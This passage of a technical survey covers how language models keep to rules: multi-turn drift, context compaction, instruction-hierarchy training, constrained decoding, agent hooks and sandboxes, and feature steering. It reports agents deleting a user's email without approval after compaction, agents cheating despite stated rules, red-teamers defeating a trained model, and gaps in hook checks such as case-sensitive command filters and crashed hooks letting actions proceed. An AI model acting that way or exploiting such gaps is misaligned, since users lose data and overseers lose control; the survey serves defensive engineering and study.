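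*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested standing rules directly. They collected rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and checked every reply in 50-turn conversations. When the user gave one rule in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given together, and by 63% when the user added the rules over time. The best of the 11 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule, 25% with three together and 40% with rules added over time.

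When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then often fell faster than it had the first time. The models could evidently still follow a rule late in a conversation if the rule was recent. The other ten models were all open-weight, and several were small. If a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which may explain some of the decline.

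*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the clearest case of a directive that is present but ineffective. Seven models received research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, and wrote and revised a proposal over six turns. In one condition the user only said "Continue", and in another the user pressed for changes with requests like "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked a separate copy of the conversation to restate the constraints.

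The models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, but many of their proposals broke them anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but failed to comply ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates are not very reliable, because most of the failures under the Opus judge were proposals that stretched a constraint rather than plainly violating it. The evidence that pressure increases violations is stronger. Human raters who did not know which condition they were reading found a violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of pressured ones.

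Pressure lowered adherence more than the number of turns did. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about 0.33 points lower under pressure than after the same number of turns of "Continue." Making the models reflect on the brief during the conversation helped some of them but not others. Reminding a model of a rule will do little if the model can already recite the rule and the latest request conflicts with it.

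Some apparent drift comes from how the directive is worded. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed simulated investments, and GPT-5 Mini did not keep perfectly to its goal when the system prompt left one requirement implicit. It kept to the goal consistently once the prompt stated the requirement.

### Too many instructions at once

The number of instructions a model can follow at once has grown very quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. According to the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given all 500. Models also favoured earlier instructions, according to the benchmark's web page, Distyl AI's *IFScale*.

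Those scores are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test in May 2026. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models scored 100% with a list of 500 words, so Arize had to extend the list to find their limits. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000.

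This benchmark therefore no longer supports the old advice to keep a prompt below 150 or 200 instructions. But including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, because the model can do it once, anywhere in the report, and the words hardly ever conflict. A directive such as "never use a pronoun" applies to every sentence, and in SEQUOR models had trouble with even three rules of that sort. Success at including a long list of keywords is poor evidence that a model will keep to a long list of prohibitions throughout a long session.

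### What compaction removes

Agents can work for hours and fill even a million-token context window. The agent's software usually then asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. These summaries tend to include the task but omit the rules about how to do it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a version of the email assistant. The experiment was motivated by a real incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. The researchers asked an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to suggest messages for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a neutral message such as "continue" led it to delete email without approval in 30 of them.

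The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. So most of the harm came from the missing text, but some summaries had also described the job as deleting promotional mail, which conflicted with the reminder.

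Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, mostly of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the rules that came at the start. Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session. Rules survived more often if they came late in the conversation, if the conversation was short, or if the user called them important. Emphasis helped only modestly, for example raising one summariser's retention from 9% to 22% in the tool-using sessions.

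They propose having a small model read each user message as it arrives and copy any standing rule into a separate list, which the software attaches to every new summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, the share of compliant choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

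The 17% figure probably exaggerates the problem for the best commercial agents, because most of the summarisers were open-weight models and many of the long conversations were shorter ones stitched together. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in Claude Code and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

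The same team watched three leading models reimplement existing programs under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule never came back. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

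Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to omit the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to copy it into a summary.

Benchmark scores can miss these losses. Changing how early compaction occurred had little effect on the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because an agent can reread its own files to see what it has built. But it cannot reread a prohibition that existed only in the conversation. Compaction can also make tasks fail. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took agent runs that had succeeded, compacted them partway through and let twelve models continue. The models completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, completed 68.5%.

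Developers can also train models to work with compaction. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded an open-weight model for both its work on the task and the summaries it wrote along the way. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose by 6.6 percentage points to 66.4%. They measured whether the agent finished the task, and training on that reward does not specifically encourage a summariser to preserve a rule that makes the task harder to finish.

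### Training a directive into the weights

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt improved the model's behaviour but took up much of the context window, so they trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they called context distillation.

The original model reads a text X with the prompt C in front of it, and the software records the probabilities it gives to each next token. A copy of the model then reads X without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights θ to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded ones. It minimises

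L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model, with a courtesy rule in its prompt, gives "gladly" a probability of 0.8 as the next word, and the copy without the rule gives it 0.3. Training pushes the 0.3 towards 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt itself would teach the model to write more text like the prompt, which is a different thing.

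The distilled model roughly matched the prompted one on Anthropic's tests. Compaction cannot remove a distilled directive, because the directive is in the model's weights. But as with any training, the change is hard to reverse and affects everyone who uses the model.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, apply a similar idea to the problem that Laban and Hayashi described. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives the whole task in one message, while the student receives the same information over several turns. Training the student to imitate the teacher brought models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

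Meta used a related trick in 2023 to make Llama 2 Chat keep to an instruction for a whole conversation. Its name, Ghost Attention, is misleading, because it changes the training data and leaves the attention formula alone. It has four steps:

1. Take a conversation of several turns and an instruction such as "Act as Napoleon".
2. Attach the instruction to every user message and let the current model write replies. With constant reminders, it usually complies.
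3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, with the training signal coming only from the final reply, since the earlier replies may not match the instruction.

The model thus learns to answer as though someone had just reminded it of the instruction. In Meta's human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention followed the instruction every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it still followed the instruction every time at turn 20. Those tests covered only hobbies and public figures, which were among the few kinds of instruction in the training data. A year later, the Harvard team tested Llama 2 Chat with a wider range of system prompts and found substantial drift, so the perfect score did not generalise.

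The Harvard researchers also compared the 7B version of Llama 2 before and after its chat training. The chat-trained version gave more attention to the system prompt, but that attention still decayed.

Newer work also shows limits to training on longer conversations. *DIAL* (2026) compares a learned method that steers the model at every token with a variant that trains extra weights and relies on a line of text to specify which behaviour to show (the condition). When the condition was given only in the first turn, the variant lost the behaviour from the second turn onwards, even after training on longer conversations, and steering at every token preserved the behaviour best. When every turn restated the condition, a prompt combined with steering did best.

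### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the problem that a model receives instructions from several sources, some of which may be hostile. Their instruction hierarchy gives the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages between the system and the user.

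They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For the first, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into compatible instructions, placed these at different levels and trained the model to follow them all. In the second, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. Robustness rose by 63% against attempts to extract the system prompt and by over 30% against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests.

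Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current version of the rule precisely. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions still allow, and C the set that the next source in the ranking would accept. Then

new B = B ∩ C if some response satisfies both; otherwise B stays as it was.

If the developer forbids deletions without approval and the user asks for short replies, the model should follow both instructions. If an incoming email contains an instruction to empty the inbox immediately, that instruction conflicts with the developer's, and the model should disregard it.

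The team trained this with simple tasks, such as "never reveal this PIN" or "output valid JSON", each with a short program to grade the response. A second model attacked by writing a conflicting message, testing whether the current version of the trained model followed it, and revising it several times before the final message went into training. The attacks became harder as training went on because the attacker's feedback always came from the latest version of the trained model.

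A model can score well on such tasks by refusing everything that looks like a secret. The team therefore added harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusals of them as failures. The average helpfulness score was 0.61 in a run without these requests, compared with 0.77 in the full version.

Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. The model's score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but its score on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

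People could still defeat the trained model. OpenAI paid 127 workers to attack the models and offered bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. Adding a monitor that checked each response reduced this to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. The training lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40. It did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, where the score was 0.86 before and after.

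The hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow when both are in its context. If a summary has dropped the rule about deletions, there is no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve, and it can't restore the rule. The hierarchy also does little to protect users' own rules, because under OpenAI's policy a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority when the two conflict. If a user says "ask me before deleting anything" in the morning and "just clear out the newsletters" in the afternoon, both instructions have the same rank, and the model has to work out whether the second was meant to cancel the first.

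## 2023 to 2026: constraints enforced by code

Even a well-trained model sometimes breaks a directive. If a rule is exact enough to program, developers can enforce it with code. Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can write, while permissions, sandboxes and hooks limit which of an agent's requests the surrounding program carries out.

### Masking illegal tokens

Much of what a model writes goes straight into other programs. An email assistant, for example, might have to give each message's label and priority as JSON, a text format with named fields. One missing bracket can stop the mail program from reading the result. Developers use a schema to specify the fields and the type of value each can hold.

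Constrained decoding turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which tokens can legally come next. Before picking each token, the software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. In a simplified version of the formula that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give in *Constrained Decoding*,

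P′(s) = P(s) / Z if token s is legal, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the legal tokens. Suppose only two tokens are legal, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Z is then 0.3, and the new probabilities are 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 and 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. It makes no difference if the model strongly preferred one of the illegal tokens.

Working out which tokens are legal is the slow part. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some early software checked every one at every step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, treated the required format as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. They avoided the repeated checks by listing the legal tokens for each state in advance.

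In the paper's example, the output must be a decimal number and the vocabulary is "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is legal. If the model picks ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain legal. The software looks up the legal tokens for the current state, so the computation per token no longer grows with the vocabulary, on average.

Willard and Louf also prompted a version of GPT-2 with the question of when Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When they allowed only a four-digit year starting with 19, it generated 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

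Masking can also distort the model's choices, because it looks only one token ahead. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this as acting "myopically". Suppose the model must label a message either "invoice" or "personal", but without masking it would most likely write "in progress". It gives the token "in" a probability of 0.9 and "personal" 0.1. Masking allows "in" because "invoice" starts that way. The model then gives "voice" a probability of 0.01, but no other token is legal, so masking raises it to 1. The message is therefore labelled "invoice" 90% of the time, even though the model without masking would be about eleven times as likely to write "personal" (0.1) as "invoice" (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009).

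### Structured Outputs

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a "JSON mode", which made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee the right fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a version that constrains the model's output to a schema the developer supplies. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, the new GPT-4o with Structured Outputs matched the schema every time, while a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40%.

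That comparison exaggerates the effect of masking, because the models also differ. OpenAI had trained the new GPT-4o to follow schemas, and training alone brought it to 93%. Masking added the last seven points, which matter a lot to a program that handles thousands of messages a day.

OpenAI used a context-free grammar, which can describe structures that a finite-state machine generally can't, such as replies nested within replies to any depth. Preparing a new schema usually took under ten seconds but could take up to a minute. OpenAI stored the result for later requests.

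Even the 100% had exceptions, since the model could still refuse an unsafe request and a length limit could cut the output off partway. Some other tools offer structured output without masking. According to *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, some leading agent frameworks instead use a prompt that tells the model to call a particular tool for its final answer.

The larger limitation is that a value can fit the schema and still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract information from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and 46.9% of its responses were right in every field. The scoring was strict enough that "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American". The comparison also included a model from the team's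 own company.

Models that rely on instructions can fail when a schema is very large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a 369-field schema for company financial reports. With a written prompt and default settings, none produced a valid output.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, and masking made every output valid. But when the task was to search the web and send an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, which the schema allowed because it required just one call. Another model made both calls, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

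### Do format limits harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that requiring a set output format can reduce a model's accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of school maths problems when it could answer in ordinary text, but only 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score hardly changed. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

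One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

The company .txt, which sells software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt pointed out that the researchers had used different prompts for the two conditions. One JSON prompt told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt found that, with better prompts, structure slightly improved the same model's accuracy on all three reasoning tasks, for example from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) called the rebuttal compelling but still found that structure can hurt performance.

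Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and of masking separately. In six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for masking. The effect was significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it appeared before any masking. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points when OpenAI's software used masking to force it to write XML, another structured format, though it rose slightly with JSON.

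Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. Hold the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the correct answer is legal. Masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by a Z that is never above 1, so

P′(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …) ≥ P(correct answer)

In experiments with eleven open-weight models, masking matched or beat unmasked generation when the prompt and expected format were the same. It helped most when the schema also ruled out impossible answers, such as a seven-letter answer to a puzzle with eight names.

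The proof is correct but limited in scope. In the "invoice" example, "personal" keeps its probability of 0.1, as the theorem requires, while "invoice" rises from 0.009 to 0.9. The proof also doesn't cover a schema that puts the answer before the reasoning. In the two 2026 papers, Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, while Lee and colleagues try to recover it. The first method is better for a developer whose program would crash on malformed text, and the second is better for testing whether format limits make a model reason worse.

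I think the original concern came mostly from bad prompts and older models. A developer can avoid much of the remaining risk by letting the model reason freely and masking tokens only in the final answer.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A request to delete message 4127 can match its schema and still cause serious harm. The second kind of hard constraint therefore applies after the agent makes a request but before the request is executed.

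In Claude Code, administrators and users can write permission rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require Claude Code to ask first. They can also attach scripts at hooks, as Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains. Before a tool runs, Claude Code passes the tool's name and arguments to the script. If the script finishes with exit code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and gives Claude the reason. If it finishes with exit code 0, the ordinary permission rules still apply. If several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the most restrictive one.

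Anthropic recommends hooks for things that must always happen, "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A hook's denial holds even if the user has switched off permission prompts. However, on some machines without settings managed by an organisation, a type of extension called a mod can approve a call that a hook blocked. Hooks can also guarantee that a directive is put back into the context window after compaction, but Claude may still not follow it.

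OpenAI controls its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask the user first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the computer's operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically confines Codex to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. With network access off, a command to upload a file fails however it is worded. A user can tell Codex never to stop for approval and still keep the sandbox, or remove the sandbox by choosing "danger-full-access".

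Larger organisations may want to apply the same rules to many agents. A policy engine is a separate program that receives a description of each request (who is acting, the action and its target) and returns a decision based on rules that administrators maintain in one place. Claude Code can send hook data to a web service, so a company could connect it to a policy engine.

### Fixed workflows

Developers can also take some decisions away from the model. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and calls the model only where it is needed. Lee and colleagues tested a very simple workflow in which the model answered freely in one call and put the answer into the required format in a second. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its writing quality score of 51.5 fell by 13.7 points with one call and by 6.1 points with two.

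For the email assistant, the code could fetch new messages, have the model mark the ones it would delete, show the list to the user and delete those the user ticks. The model has no delete tool in this design, so it cannot skip the approval step, even if compaction has removed the rule from its context. The model can still mark the wrong messages, and a hurried user can tick them.

A workflow is less flexible than an agent. If a user asks the assistant to find the contract Ana mentioned and send it to whoever handles renewals, an agent can work out the steps, but a workflow can do this only if the programmer planned for a similar request.

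### What "deterministic" covers

Anthropic writes that hooks give "deterministic control". A deterministic procedure always gives the same result for the same input. A script that compares a file path with a list is deterministic, and so is one that rejects any payment above $100.

Hooks that ask a Claude model to decide are not constraints enforced by code, because the model is following a directive in a prompt. This includes the experimental hooks in which the model can first read files and use tools for up to 50 turns. Codex has a similar option that sends approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. That agent follows a written policy, so it also relies on a directive in a prompt. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, which leaves more of the decisions to fixed limits.

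A check can also fail to run properly. If a Claude Code hook script crashes with an exit code other than 0 or 2, the action usually goes ahead. The same happens by default if a hook depends on a web service that is down. Developers can set a hook to block on failure, and should do so for irreversible actions. Claude Code also overrides some limits by design. For example, a hook can keep Claude working until the tests pass, but Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks Claude from stopping eight times in a row without a tool call in between.

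A deterministic check can also be wrong in the same way every time. One of Anthropic's sample scripts blocks shell commands that contain "drop table", an instruction to delete a table from a database. The search is case-sensitive, so it would miss "DROP TABLE", and programmers commonly write the instruction in capitals. Another sample looks for "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and its contents, but would miss "rm -fr", which does the same thing.

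These are teaching examples, but any script that reads commands has to account for every way of writing them. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample hook for protecting files covers only the editing tools, so Claude could still change the files with shell commands. Permission rules catch some of those commands, and Anthropic points users to a sandbox to limit which files commands can write to. The sandbox protects files better because it restricts what a command can do, however the command is written.

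### The email assistant's two rules

Code is a good way to enforce the deletion rule. The developer could build the list of approved messages into the schema, so that masking stops the model from naming any other message in a delete request. But a schema controls only the text of the request. If the mail service deletes a whole conversation when it receives the number of one message, both the schema and a hook would allow a request that deletes eleven messages nobody approved. The programmer therefore has to know what the delete command does.

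A safer arrangement gives the assistant account permission to read and send mail but not to delete it. A separate program, which the assistant cannot control, deletes messages after the user clicks to approve the deletion. If that program fails, the messages stay where they are.

Courtesy is much harder to enforce. A schema can require a greeting and a closing line, and masking can ban a list of insults, but Chavan's "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." email would pass both tests if it had a greeting and a closing line. Code can instead hold every email until the user has read it and pressed "send". The hold is a hard constraint, but the user must still judge whether each email is courteous, and may not want to read forty drafts a day.

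## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI find and steer internal features

Code cannot test an email for courtesy, but a model that can write both courteous and curt emails probably represents the difference somewhere in its activations. To capture such a difference with the steering vectors of 2023, researchers had to think of it beforehand and write contrasting examples. Anthropic and OpenAI instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activations into a very large number of directions, called features. They then looked at what each feature responded to and named it.

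Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two hypotheses behind the method. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The second, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than that space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are true, most individual units help represent several concepts, and OpenAI's sentiment neuron was an exception.

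### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, reads a residual-stream vector x and computes a value for every feature i:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

The second, the decoder, multiplies each value by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts w, d and both sets of b to minimise the average, over a huge number of tokens, of

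‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the features' values, so that training favors reconstructing each vector from only a few features. Each value is multiplied by the length of its direction, d_i, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

The toy model from 2023, with two numbers in its residual stream, could have three features: "courtesy" at (1, 0), "invoices" at (0, 1) and "refunds" at (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) perfectly as 1.2 of courtesy plus 1.6 of invoices, or as 2 of refunds. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the second.

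The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers name each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them. The meaning of a steering vector made from contrasting examples is known from the start, but someone has to write the examples. The autoencoder doesn't need such examples and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, though it requires a great deal of computing power.

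### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic first found and steered features in a very small model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, split the activity of a one-layer transformer's 512 neurons into thousands of features. One responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. Forcing the Arabic feature on made the model write in Arabic script. The model was too small for practical use, though, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one.

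Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using the version that Anthropic's customers had. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active features.

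One of those features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations for how well the text matched the label. Strong activations matched closely, while weak ones often came from text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds whenever its concept is present.

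OpenAI published its own study, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, in June 2024. The team, led by Gao, included Radford and Sutskever, who had found the sentiment neuron seven years earlier. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

Their main change was to drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest feature values for each token, setting the rest to zero. A penalty shrinks the feature values. In the toy model with λ at 0.1, the best value for "refunds" is 1.95 instead of 2, because a slightly lower value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Keeping the top k avoids this and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. With some other changes to training, it also left only 7% of the features unused.

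The autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-4's activations was still far from complete. When Gao and colleagues substituted it for the original activations, the model predicted about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also switched features off one at a time and measured how the predictions changed, but they did not try to steer what GPT-4 wrote. OpenAI took up steering in 2025, using features linked to a model's persona.

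### Steering by fixing a feature's value

To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues hold it at a chosen value c, which they call clamping. The program computes the feature's current value, works out the difference from c, and writes only that difference back into the residual stream:

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

The part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. This matters because replacing x with the reconstruction would make the model's output worse even without steering.

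In the toy model, "refunds" has a value of 2. Clamping it to 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and turns (1.2, 1.6) into (3, 4). If the feature were already at 5, clamping would change nothing, whereas the 2023 steering formula adds the same amount every time. Clamping has the same weakness as the sentiment neuron experiment, because it discards the value the model computed for that feature.

The researchers set c to a multiple of the feature's highest observed value. When they clamped a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They also found a feature for functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum and showed Claude a function that multiplies, with the inputs 1 and 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

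When the team set a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a program that had no errors. When they set it to minus five times the maximum and gave Claude a program with a misspelled variable, Claude printed the answer that the correct program would have produced. Claude rewrote the program without the bug when the team also added an extra prompt marker at the end of the text, though they warn that this depended on the details of the prompt. Turning the feature down to get better code might therefore make a model fix bugs or overlook them.

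Templeton and colleagues called feature steering "remarkably effective", but their evidence was a set of picked examples, with no success rates.

### Golden Gate Claude

When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version steered with this feature, called Golden Gate Claude, online for about a day. When users asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic produced this behavior without retraining the model or adding a system prompt about the bridge.

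The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is probably the best-known example of steering, and it works differently from a written order to talk about the bridge. An order such as "Mention the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks about San Francisco" contains a condition and an action, so a model that reads it can leave the bridge out of an answer about pasta. Clamping has no condition, so it raises the same concept at every token, whatever the subject, and the model has no text from which it could work out an exception.

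The email assistant would have the same problem. Clamping a courtesy feature to a high value might fill every message with thanks and good wishes, including a two-line warning that a colleague's account has been hacked.

However, a clamped feature, like any steering vector, stays in effect after compaction. This is a considerable advantage over a sentence in a system prompt when the directive amounts to doing more of something all the time.

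### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months after the demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering instead of presenting selected examples. Researchers led by Durmus chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, and tested whether steering them could make the model less biased without making it less capable. They added a constant amount of each feature's direction, as in the 2023 formula, rather than clamping the feature. They varied this amount, which they called the steering factor, between −20 and 20.

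The researchers measured the model's ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for every feature. They refer readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the method, so a factor of 5 probably means five times a feature's maximum activation. If so, the factor of ten that made Claude describe itself as a bridge was well into the damaging range.

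Within the safe range, they measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. They also gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The changes below are from raising the factor from −5 to 5, except in the first row, where it rose from 0 to 5.

| Feature | Effect on a related measure | Effect on a less related measure |
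|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Overall bias down about 3%; age bias down 17%; disability bias down 7% | |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias up 10% | Age bias up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47%; anti-immigration answers down from 25% to almost none | |
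| A feature for immigration | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | |

Steering could shift the model's answers a long way, but it was hard to predict which answers would shift. The anti-abortion feature affected answers about immigration more than five times as strongly as the immigration feature did, although it did not appear to be active in texts about immigration. Despite its name, turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias, and it affected age bias even more.

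Anthropic offers two explanations for the gender result. The steered model may have focused on gender so much that the benchmark counted its answers as biased. Alternatively, the feature's label may be misleading, because it describes the topic of the passages that activate the feature, and a passage about gender bias can either condemn it or display it.

The best results came from two features, "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality". Turning up either one tended to lower all nine bias scores, though the second also slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. Turning up a third, "political neutrality and independence", raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, the share that an even split between two options would give.

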